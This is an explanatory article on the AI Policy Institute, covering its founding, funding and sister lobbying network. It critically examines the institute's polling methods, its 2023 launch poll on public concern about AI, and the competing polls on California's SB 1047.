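# The AI Policy Institute: polling and advocacy on AI risk in the United States

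## What the AI Policy Institute is and how it makes its polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), also called the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, is an American think tank that polls voters about artificial intelligence and shares the results with lawmakers and the press. Daniel Colson launched it in August 2023, within a year of ChatGPT bringing AI into everyday politics, and still runs it. AIPI works mainly on extreme risks, such as an AI system causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. It favours binding safety rules for the companies that build the most capable systems, and its polls have regularly found that most Americans do too.

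AIPI's poll findings appear in news stories and, by its own account, in meetings with senior policymakers of both parties. AIPI has a declared interest in the results, so its aims, funding and methods matter when interpreting them.

### Founding and purpose

Before working on AI policy, Colson co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, which recruits executive assistants. He also helped the writer Samo Burja with *Great Founder Theory*, a long manuscript on sociology.

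AIPI announced its launch in a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which openly described how it meant to gain influence through polling. AIPI argued that politicians respond to voters, so a poll showing a large majority for slowing AI down gives them a reason to support doing so. It expected that lawmakers who came to it for polling data would then also treat it as an expert on policy. AIPI said the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and recommend legislation, and that it would fill that gap.

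AIPI also acknowledged a weakness in this plan in the release: AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Voters had views on it but cared more about other things, and politicians can safely ignore a majority's views on AI if that majority votes on the cost of living. For the plan to work, AIPI therefore had to raise public concern as well as measure it, and these two aims can conflict. AIPI had only one poll when it described its core mission as being "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns". An organisation with that mission has a motive to ask questions that will show a concerned majority and to leave out those that might not. Parties and companies that commission polls have the same motive. It does not make their figures false, but such figures deserve trust only as far as outsiders can check them.

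The AI Policy Institute's early press releases mixed polling with advocacy. In *Poll*, a release on a December 2023 survey of 1,222 adults, Colson went in one sentence from describing what Americans understand about AI to calling for "yield and stop signs through public policy interventions".

AIPI has since softened its public language. An earlier version of its About page, *Our Mission*, described it as "a research and advocacy non-profit" that sought "political solutions" to catastrophic risk. AIPI now calls itself "an independent research organization dedicated to advancing public understanding". It used to describe proof of voter support as "essential to building the political will for effective policies", and now says its research helps to ensure that decisions "account for public priorities and concerns". Its 2026 home page offers "independent research and polling" and does not mention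 advocacy.

In 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) told potential donors on Manifund, a website where charitable projects publicly ask for money, that it helps "align political incentives" through polling that shows elected officials what voters prefer. It warned that without funding, "industry-funded narratives" would meet less resistance. This purpose looks much the same as in 2023. Calling AIPI "independent" is fair if it means independent of AI companies, but misleading if a reader takes it to mean that AIPI has no side.

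### Money and legal form

There is little public information on AIPI's finances, and most of it comes from that fundraising page. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025, held about $1.8 million when it wrote the page, and set a 2026 budget of $3.87 million, about three and a half times what it spent in 2025. Roughly 55% of the budget goes to staff. Another 25% covers polling, research, events and convenings combined, so the surveys for which AIPI is best known cost less than a million dollars a year.

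AIPI's only large donor on the public record is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and funds much work on AI risk. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of evaluators proposes how to divide his money. The fund recommended $142,000 for AIPI in 2024 and $1,635,000 in 2025, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Both grants were for general support rather than for a particular poll.

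AIPI put its income over twelve months at about $2.3 million. The 2025 grant covers about 70% of that, and the remaining $665,000 or so is from individuals whom AIPI does not name. It is also not public who paid for the 2023 launch, including the first poll.

American charities file an annual tax return, Form 990, that anyone can read, but none in AIPI's own name appears to be public. This is probably because both of Tallinn's grants went to the Hack Foundation, a charity that receives money on behalf of projects like AIPI and reports it in its own accounts. AIPI calls itself a 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities whose donors can deduct their gifts, but it may be referring to the Hack Foundation's status rather than its own.

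The fundraising page also has short biographies of seven staff members. Their backgrounds are in defence policy, forecasting, business, AI governance research and communications on Capitol Hill, and none of the biographies includes a career in survey research.

### The AI Policy Network

A 501(c)(3) may lobby only to a limited extent, so organisations that want to do more lobbying often set up a second body under section 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" groups. These groups may lobby freely for their cause, but their donors get no tax deduction. Neither kind of organisation has to publish its donors' names. AIPI's counterpart is the AI Policy Network, which Colson also founded and directs. AIPI's About page describes it as "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit" that he runs "separately".

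AIPI and the network are legally separate but share senior staff. Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon, is president of AIPI and directs the network's dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to a Federation of American Scientists profile, *Mark Beall, Jr*. Peter Wildeford is head of policy at both organizations, according to *Peter Wildeford*, a page from the research training programme MATS. Jeffrey Starr, AIPI's chief operating officer, signed the lobbying report that the network filed in April 2026. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), which released polls of competitive House and Senate races early that year, quotes Beall in his role at the network, speaking of "our polling", and calls the network a "sister advocacy organization".

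The AI Policy Network began federal lobbying in 2025. Skyline Capitol, a Washington firm, registered to lobby for it that April, with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart as one of three lobbyists (*Lobbying Registration*, 2025). A year later, the network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) listed those three and three others, two of whom had worked for Democrats in Congress. Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying filings, put the network's lobbying spending for the first three quarters of 2025 at $349,000, including $85,000 paid to Skyline. Skyline's total later reached $130,000, according to congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*.

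AIPI polls on bills that its sister organisation lobbies on, and the same few people lead both. The sister organisation's 2026 lobbying report lists the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would shield AI company employees who report dangers, and funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. In June 2026 AIPI asked voters whether they supported the whistleblower bill, by name, and whether Congress should authorise the testing office. Lobbying reports list subjects and not positions, but the network is unlikely to oppose either measure.

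### From questionnaire to published figure

AIPI hired YouGov, a British polling company, to run its first poll. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023. AIPI later began running its polls itself. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on its June 2026 poll, describes its method most clearly.

AIPI's staff wrote the questions and reviewed them internally. They then bought access to respondents through Cint, a marketplace that connects researchers with opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. In two days, 1,007 likely voters completed the questionnaire. Some items were attention checks, which typically have one obviously right answer and catch people who click without reading. AIPI kept respondents who failed these checks but gave their answers less weight.

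A web panel never matches the electorate, so the pollster then weights the responses, counting some respondents more and others less until the sample has the right shares of certain groups. AIPI weights by gender, race, education, age and vote in the last presidential election. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives the raw head counts, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the final shares. The sample of 1,007 included 185 Black respondents (18%) and 55 Hispanic respondents (5%), but each group makes up 11% of the weighted results. On average, a Black respondent therefore counted as about 0.6 of a person and a Hispanic respondent as two. The correction for turnout was larger. Only 823 respondents had voted in 2024, but voters make up 95% of the weighted sample, so a nonvoter counted on average as little more than a quarter of a person.

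Finally, AIPI publishes toplines, which give each question in full with its totals, and crosstabs, which break the answers down by party, age, race and so on. This is good practice, and it lets anyone judge whether a question was fair. But both documents contain only totals, and without the individual answers nobody outside AIPI can redo the weighting or try a different one.

### What the margin of error covers

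A poll of a sample will miss the true figure by some amount through chance alone. For a random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* gives a certain answer, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The factor 1.96 sets the range so that it would contain the true figure in 95 polls out of 100. Pollsters quote the margin for an even split in opinion, when it is widest. For a sample of 1,007 people, that margin is 3.1 percentage points, but AIPI reported 4.2.

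The larger margin of error, 4.2 points, is more accurate because uneven weights reduce precision. If half of 100 respondents count one and a half times and the other half count half a time, the sample is only as precise as 80 equally weighted people, which pollsters call the effective sample size. A margin of 4.2 points implies an effective sample of about 545, so weighting reduced the June 2026 poll's precision as much as losing nearly half of its interviews would have.

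The same calculation works for other AIPI polls. TIME reported the sample size and margin of error for a June 2024 poll, and the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*, a copy of the results of a January 2025 survey, gives both figures.

| Poll | Respondents | Reported margin | Margin if random | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (YouGov) | 1,001 | ±3.3 | ±3.1 | about 880 (88%) |
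| June 2024 | 1,040 | ±3.4 | ±3.0 | about 830 (80%) |
| January 2025 | 1,228 | ±3.5 | ±2.8 | about 785 (64%) |
| January 2026, House districts | 2,830 | ±2.4 | ±1.8 | about 1,670 (59%) |
| February 2026, Senate states | 3,969 | ±2.1 | ±1.6 | about 2,180 (55%) |
| June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | about 545 (54%) |

Pollsters do not all calculate margins in the same way, so the comparison is rough. Still, the effective sample size after weighting has fallen steadily as a share of the full sample. The attention checks, which AIPI lists among its weights in 2026 but not in January 2025, may be part of the reason. The panels may also match the electorate less well now than YouGov's did.

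A more basic problem is that the margin-of-error formula assumes respondents were selected at random, whereas people in an opt-in panel chose to join. If people who sign up for paid surveys think differently about technology from people who don't, a larger sample won't reduce the resulting error, and weighting will remove it only to the extent that it follows age, education or the other traits in the weights. For such a panel, the margin of error describes how much the result might vary if AIPI repeated the poll on similar panels, not how far the result might be from the truth.

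How much this matters depends on the question. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, its head of survey methods, warns of bogus respondents who rush through opt-in surveys for the money and tend to answer "yes" or "approve". Pew recruits its own panel by post from randomly chosen addresses, so Kennedy is defending a rival and more expensive method. But she grants that opt-in polls can come close to random ones when they measure what all adults think about a topic, which is most of what AIPI does. They are less reliable for young adults and for rare behaviours or beliefs. By that standard, AIPI's national totals on a choice between two policies are fairly safe from this kind of error. Its agree-or-disagree items are more exposed, because careless respondents tend to agree, which pushes all the results in one direction. Its figures for voters aged 18 to 34 are also more exposed,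 and the June 2026 sample had only 215 of them.

AIPI answers doubts about its panels with a validation study. According to the June 2026 report, it paid YouGov in 2023 to ask the same target population a set of AIPI's questions in identical words, and the results "tracked closely across items". The report describes the study in one sentence, without listing the questions, giving figures or providing a link, so readers cannot tell how closely the results matched. Even with the data, the study could resolve only some of the doubts. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, and two such panels can agree with each other while both differ from the country. Because the wording was identical, the study could not test whether the wording affected the answers. The study is also three years older than the poll it is meant to support, and AIPI's samples came to need much heavier weighting in those years.

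### Newsrooms first

AIPI often gives a poll to one newsroom before anyone else sees it. The newsroom gets an exclusive, and AIPI gets an article devoted to its numbers, usually with a quotation from Colson. The disadvantage for readers is that the first account appears before other pollsters can review the questions.

News stories about AIPI's polls differ in how fully they describe the institute. In July 2024 TIME reported on a poll "shared exclusively" with it and described AIPI as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path". Later that month Politico's technology newsletter ran an exclusive on what voters wanted from a second Trump term. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, called the source "The Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute" and did not mention its advocacy, but he did report two versions of a question. In one, respondents favored keeping Americans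 safe from AI over staying ahead of China by 15 points. In the other, they favored guarding AI from China over free speech by 43 points.

In January 2025, Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* presented a survey that AIPI had conducted "for Transformer", a publication on AI policy. The article does not make clear who paid for the survey or who chose the questions. Respondents compared three policies in pairs. Safety mandates beat no regulation by 73% to 7% and beat a ban by 58% to 20%. A ban beat no regulation by 48% to 18%, with a third of respondents unsure. Transformer linked to the full wording, but told readers that the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than have no guardrails. Respondents were in fact offered a narrower ban on building systems larger than the existing ones, "for the time being", until research had shown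 them to be safe.

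## The 2023 launch poll and whether its findings hold up

AIPI based its launch on a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. YouGov weighted the sample by gender, age, race, education and region, according to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023). AIPI released the first results on 9 August.

The AI Policy Institute reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. It also reported that 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% were mainly excited. According to the poll, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%) were about equally likely to believe this. Colson contrasted their agreement with a politics in which "nearly every issue is polarized".

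The Hill reported the 72% and 76% figures at launch in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. The *Polls and surveys* page of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, includes the 72% and 8% figures. Academic researchers Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite the poll's result on technology executives in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.

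### Conflicting figures

Two of the headline numbers exist in more than one version. AIPI's release first said that 83% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, then gave 86% a few lines later. In 2026, AIPI's home page still gave 83%, but the share in favor of slowing down AI had changed to 82%, a figure that had already appeared in the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* in the week of the launch.

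AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the research group updated until January 2024, records the poll's toplines item by item. It shows that 28% of voters called an accidental catastrophe extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, for a total of 86%. Rounding can shift a sum of three percentages by at most 1.5 points, so the 83% figure cannot come from these answers. It is probably a mistake that AIPI never corrected.

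The two slowdown figures come from different questions. In one, voters read brief arguments and then chose between "We should go slowly and deliberately" (82%) and "We should speed up development" (8%). In the other, 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose moving faster. AIPI's release paired the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first, so the 72% to 8% result that PauseAI and others repeat does not match any question in the survey. The error overstates the second question's 60-point lead for slowing down by only four points.

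The 82% and 8% on the home page do belong together, but AIPI describes the 82% as people who "prefer slowing down" AI. A voter who thinks companies already go slowly and deliberately could want them to continue that way without wanting them to slow down.

AIPI also changed the meaning of the 76%. The poll asked voters how concerned they were about a threat to the human race, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. AIPI reported all of them as people who "believe" that AI could pose such a threat, but someone can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they consider very unlikely.

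### The slowdown question

The survey had four questions about slowing or pausing AI, and support fell as the proposals became firmer.

| Statement or proposal | In favour | Against | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately" (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" | 72% | 12% | 16% |
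| AI progress being "stopped or significantly slowed" would be a good thing | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |

These answers come from one sample, so a difference between samples cannot explain the drop. Respondents can endorse care and deliberation without giving anything up, but a legally enforced pause has obvious drawbacks. 49% of voters supported a pause, still about twice as many as opposed it. AIPI included the 72% in its launch release but left out the 49%. It had promised to publish its results on policy proposals two days later.

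In the first two questions, voters had to choose between slower and faster. Other pollsters that year offered the current pace as a third option and found much less support for slowing down. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First asked 2,052 Americans what should happen to AI development. AI Impacts lists the result as 33% for slowing it, 11% for accelerating it and 39% for continuing at about the same pace. The shares for slowing down and for keeping the same pace add up to 72%, exactly AIPI's figure for slowing down, and the shares wanting to go faster nearly match as well. The exact match is luck, but a rough match is what one would expect if most people who were content with the current pace picked "slow down" when they had to pick a direction.

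Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion between March and July. Dreksler and colleagues note that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI and other nonhuman minds, found in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. AIPI's 72% is 23 points higher than the 49% in AIMS and 39 points higher than Public First's 33%. By these comparisons, between a third and a half of the people in AIPI's 72% would have given a milder answer if they had been able to. This estimate is rough because AIPI surveyed voters while the other two surveyed adults in general, and because thinking that AI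 is moving too fast is not quite the same as wanting somebody to slow it down.

A question with two answers can still be useful. Lawmakers voting on a bill also have to choose a side, and it helps them to know which way people without a firm view lean. Pollsters with no stake in AI safety have asked similar questions and got similar results:

- Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted speed even at the price of mistakes.
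- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Gallup asked people to weigh rules for AI safety and data security against speed. Only 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure, which leaves 80% for the rules.

The wording in these polls was at least as loaded as AIPI's, since few people will say they want mistakes. Polls that ask people to choose between care and haste normally seem to find near 80% favoring care, regardless of who runs them.

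By 2026 a majority of Americans said AI was moving too fast even when a poll offered "about right" as an answer. In a poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 22% thought the pace about right and 1% thought it too slow. Majorities of Democrats (71%) and Republicans (66%) chose "too quickly". Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a lower figure from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said AI was moving too fast. That poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores. The AI industry had opposed Bores when he ran for Congress in New York, so the poll's sponsor had no reason to want a low figure.

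Few people in any of these surveys want AI development to go faster, as AIPI correctly reported in 2023. But its claim that a large majority wanted a slowdown depended on leaving out the middle answer, and better evidence for such a majority came only later.

### A test of the wording

Critics of advocacy polls often suspect that the text respondents read before answering influences their answers. YouGov tested this in April 2023, three months before AIPI's poll. It had first asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question began with the statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and it included no opposing view. YouGov (2023) found 69% in support, of whom 41% were strongly in favour.

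YouGov then ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens, in which each of three groups saw a different version of the question. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the case for a pause and 60% with both sides of the argument. These differences are small, but with only about 330 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of seven points, so the poll rules out a very large effect from the introduction but not a modest one.

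Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has often surveyed the public on AI risk, repeated the question later that month with 2,444 adults. It replaced "more than 1,000" technology leaders with "some", added that other technology leaders disagreed, and offered a neutral option. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral. This result is very close to AIPI's own for a legally enforced pause.

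Across these versions, support for a pause ranged from about half to two thirds and was always at least twice as high as opposition. Changing the introduction seems to matter less than adding a middle answer. The evidence on middle answers is weaker, though, because it comes from comparing separate polls rather than from randomly dividing respondents within a single poll.

### Concern about AI

AIPI's figures on general concern hold up well. Days after AIPI's poll, Pew asked a similar question of 11,201 adults from its randomly recruited panel. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 10% were more excited and 36% felt both equally. AIPI had 62% concerned, 21% excited and 16% neutral. Pew's "equally" answer drew people from both sides but proportionally more of the excited, so concerned people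 outnumbered excited ones by about five to one in Pew's survey and three to one in AIPI's.

In AIPI's poll, 82% of voters agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted". This wording is vulnerable to acquiescence bias, since some people agree with almost any statement, but the bias evidently did not create the result. When the polling company Ipsos asked about trust in June 2023, 83% said they did not trust the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, and 15% said they did.

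The figures on human extinction are much less secure. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Three months later, AIPI's poll, run by the same company, found 76%. The answer scales probably explain much of the difference. AIPI's scale offered three degrees of concern and "not at all", so a slightly worried voter had to choose "somewhat concerned" or deny any concern. YouGov also offered "not very concerned". When YouGov (2026) repeated its question in spring 2026, 45% were concerned, 22% were not very concerned and 16% were not concerned at all. The share with no concern was almost the same as the 18% in AIPI's poll, but the two polls counted slightly concerned people differently.

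Two other polls tested one of the same statements as AIPI, with the same wording. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In AIPI's poll, 70% of voters agreed with it. The month before AIPI's poll, Rethink Priorities had found 59% agreement and YouGov 55%, both among all adults. Part of the gap may be due to the difference between voters and all adults. More of it may be due to earlier questions in AIPI's poll, if respondents were already thinking about hacking, weapons and catastrophes when they reached the statement.

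Surveys from 2026 show that the public is still worried about AI, though many people are in the middle. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling what effect AI would have on the country over ten years. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39% said negative, 18% positive, and 35% equally positive and negative. In YouGov's spring survey, which let people choose any number of feelings about AI from a list, 47% chose "concerned" and 16% chose "excited".

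Support for regulation falls much less when a survey offers a middle answer. In the same Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. YouGov found 75% in favour of more regulation and 4% in favour of less. The evidence is therefore stronger for AIPI's broader argument, that voters want the government to act, than for the slowdown figure it led with.

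The parties are no longer as close as AIPI found them in 2023, at least on regulation. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. That 22-point gap is still small by current standards. In its spring survey, Annenberg had also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that the parties were closer on AI regulation than on any of the others.

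There is also some evidence that these opinions are real. Rethink Priorities worried in 2023 that people were giving "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot about a subject they had never considered. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, so their views of AI's future were about as consistent as their reports of their own habits.

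### How much voters care

AIPI attributed AI's low salience in 2023 to the technology's "moderate impacts" up to then. Other evidence from that year confirms that voters ranked AI low. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) cites Gallup data in which fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important problem.

Rethink Priorities found little everyday worry either. In its April 2023 survey, 72% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. That question can miss people who fear AI but think nuclear war more likely. But only 9% thought AI-caused extinction even moderately likely in the next ten years, and 22% in the next fifty. More people expected AI to do good overall than harm, by 48% to 31%.

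This is awkward for AIPI, which noted in its launch release that public discussion had centred on jobs and said it would concentrate on catastrophes and extinction. But when AIPI offered its own respondents seven risks, they were most concerned about criminals using AI to hack their personal data.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) directly tested which subjects might move people to act. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each message came up about three times per person, enough to rank them all. Jobs came first, children also scored highly, and existential risk came last.

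The method measures only relative appeal, so the theme in last place might still persuade many people. Only three messages represented each theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole score for mental health. The researchers did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or called a representative. They want stronger AI rules, and they use the result to argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Even with these limits, the test gives AIPI little reason to think that its main subject is the one most likely to win votes.

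AI has since become more important to voters. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. According to its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue gained as much that year, and AI drew level with crime and taxes. Far more people still chose inflation and living costs (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) or health care (41%). In the September poll for Bores's organisation, as Gold reported, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

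## Competing polls on California's bill SB 1047

AIPI's launch poll was about AI in general. In 2024, AIPI polled Californians on SB 1047, a bill their legislature was about to vote on. The bill's opponents promoted a poll with the opposite result.

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies to test whether AI models that cost more than $100 million to train could cause catastrophic harm, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules and given legal protection to employees who reported dangers. It would also have created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups and, in its earlier versions, a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee compliance.

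Before SB 1047, AIPI had polled on a forerunner, SB 294. It surveyed 1,105 Californians in October 2023 with Encode Justice, a youth group that later co-sponsored SB 1047. According to AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, 74% wanted to require companies to test and certify powerful models and 7% did not. Respondents also preferred, by 68% to 32%, that California lead on AI rules rather than protect its business climate. Those two figures include no undecided respondents. When AIPI asked a similar question in July 2024 and allowed "not sure", 57% wanted California to lead, 16% wanted it to avoid harsh rules and 27% were unsure.

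### Four polls from July to September 2024

| Poll | Dates | Respondents | Margin | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | ±3.1 | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% | 13% |

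Bold Decision's poll is not necessarily the most precise, even though its margin of error is the smallest. That margin is the figure for a random sample of 1,005 people, with no allowance for weighting. AIPI's July margin of ±5.2 percentage points allows for weighting, and implies that its 1,000 interviews gave only about as much precision as 355 equally weighted ones.

In July, AIPI summarised the bill and gave arguments from both sides before asking respondents for their view of it. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) also reports results for eight parts of the bill, which AIPI presented without counterarguments. Support ranged from 53% for the Frontier Model Division to 74% for safety measures on advanced models.

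Colson called this a "decisive public mandate" in the press release, AIPI's *New Poll*. Respondents were less decisive about how their state representatives should vote, with 47% wanting them to vote for the bill, 15% against it and 38% unsure. AIPI also wrongly stated that support was "even higher" among independents, at 51%, when overall support was 59%. The release omitted the Republican figure, 44%, and put support for compulsory testing at 73%, but the toplines show 67%.

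AIPI aimed its early August poll at a particular opponent, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener changed it, and the poll asked voters about those changes. AIPI reported that 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only afterwards. Voters also favored broad over narrow protection for whistleblowers, again by 69% to 17%, and wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division by 56% to 16%.

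These questions made Anthropic's position sound simpler than it was. On the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, recalled one of the company's complaints, that the whistleblower rules would have covered janitors and cafeteria workers. Poll respondents who prefer "broad" protection may not have such workers in mind. Wiener did not treat the results as binding, and on 15 August he amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's concerns and dropped the Frontier Model Division.

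### How each pollster described the bill

| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests; makes developers liable for catastrophes if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | Creates an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed"; could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars | Requires safety protocols, audits and certification; creates a state board; lets the attorney general sue |
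| Case for | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so developers must take precautions | None | Much the same as in July |
| Case against | Hurts innovation, adds red tape, drives companies away, hits small and open-source developers; supporters are "fear mongering" | "Burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs away | Could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which competition and safety research need |
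| Which side came last | Opponents | Opponents | Supporters |

Bold Decision also primed respondents before it mentioned the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows that the question before the one on SB 1047 cited estimates that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Respondents then read that SB 1047 might drive investment and jobs away. Rosenblatt writes in the summary that voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs, but the pollster raised that concern itself, and none of the five published questions asked respondents what concerned them.

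The description was also misleading. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Few small startups spend that much. Bold Decision had more basis for mentioning a new agency, since the Frontier Model Division was still in the bill when the firm did its interviews.

AIPI's July wording was much fairer, but not neutral. It introduced the bill by describing its purpose, and few people oppose safety tests or "appropriate precautions". AIPI also included an insult about "fear-mongering" in the opponents' argument, which may have made it less persuasive. But it gave opponents slightly more words than supporters and put their argument last. AIPI used the "fear-mongering" line again in early August, when 70% of respondents agreed more with supporters' arguments and 16% with opponents'.

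The bill's sponsors also commissioned polls, which showed the highest support. In May, David Binder Research found 77% of Californians in favour in a survey for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of 1,136 registered voters nationwide wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. In their questions, both pollsters described companies testing for dangers such as biological weapons and adding "reasonable safeguards" if they found any, but neither included an opposing argument.

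Support for SB 1047 was 28% when Californians read only the case against it, between 59% and 70% when AIPI gave them both sides, and 77% when they read only a favourable description. Differences in dates and samples probably explain little of this gap of nearly 50 points. Many respondents were probably hearing of the bill for the first time and judging it by the description they were given. Even so, a clear majority supported the bill in every two-sided version of the question, which suggests that Californians leaned towards it when they knew little about it.

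### The push-poll dispute

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted Bold Decision's result just before the final votes in late August, and Politico's California newsletter carried it. The Chamber had not yet published the poll's questions, but the journalist Garrison Lovely obtained them and printed the wording in The American Prospect.

Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill". A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told Lovely that the question was badly biased, and was surprised that only 46% of respondents had opposed the bill. Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the wording came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. Her reply answers the charge that the fines were invented, but doesn't explain why the question omitted the cost threshold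 and all the arguments for the bill.

Bold Decision's poll of 1,005 people was a real survey with a loaded question, not a push poll in the strict sense. A push poll is campaigning disguised as research, and it has to reach far more people to affect a vote. Bold Decision measured how voters react to the opponents' message when they hear no rebuttal. Campaigns often test messages this way, but the result does not show what voters think of the bill.

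Opponents made a milder charge against the polls that favoured SB 1047, dismissing them as biased. An opinion article in The Guardian acknowledged in October that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all of them. The strategist who criticised the Chamber's question defended AIPI, saying that it "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", though people could argue about which ones it chose.

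The sponsors did not apply this standard consistently. Teri Olle, director of co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Three weeks later she promoted the national YouGov poll, whose question included no argument against the bill.

### The joint poll with Dean Ball

AIPI responded to the criticism by writing a poll with Ball, an opponent who was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He and Colson developed the questions and wording together. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, called this an "adversarial collaboration", a study that two opponents design together so that neither can later blame the method for the result.

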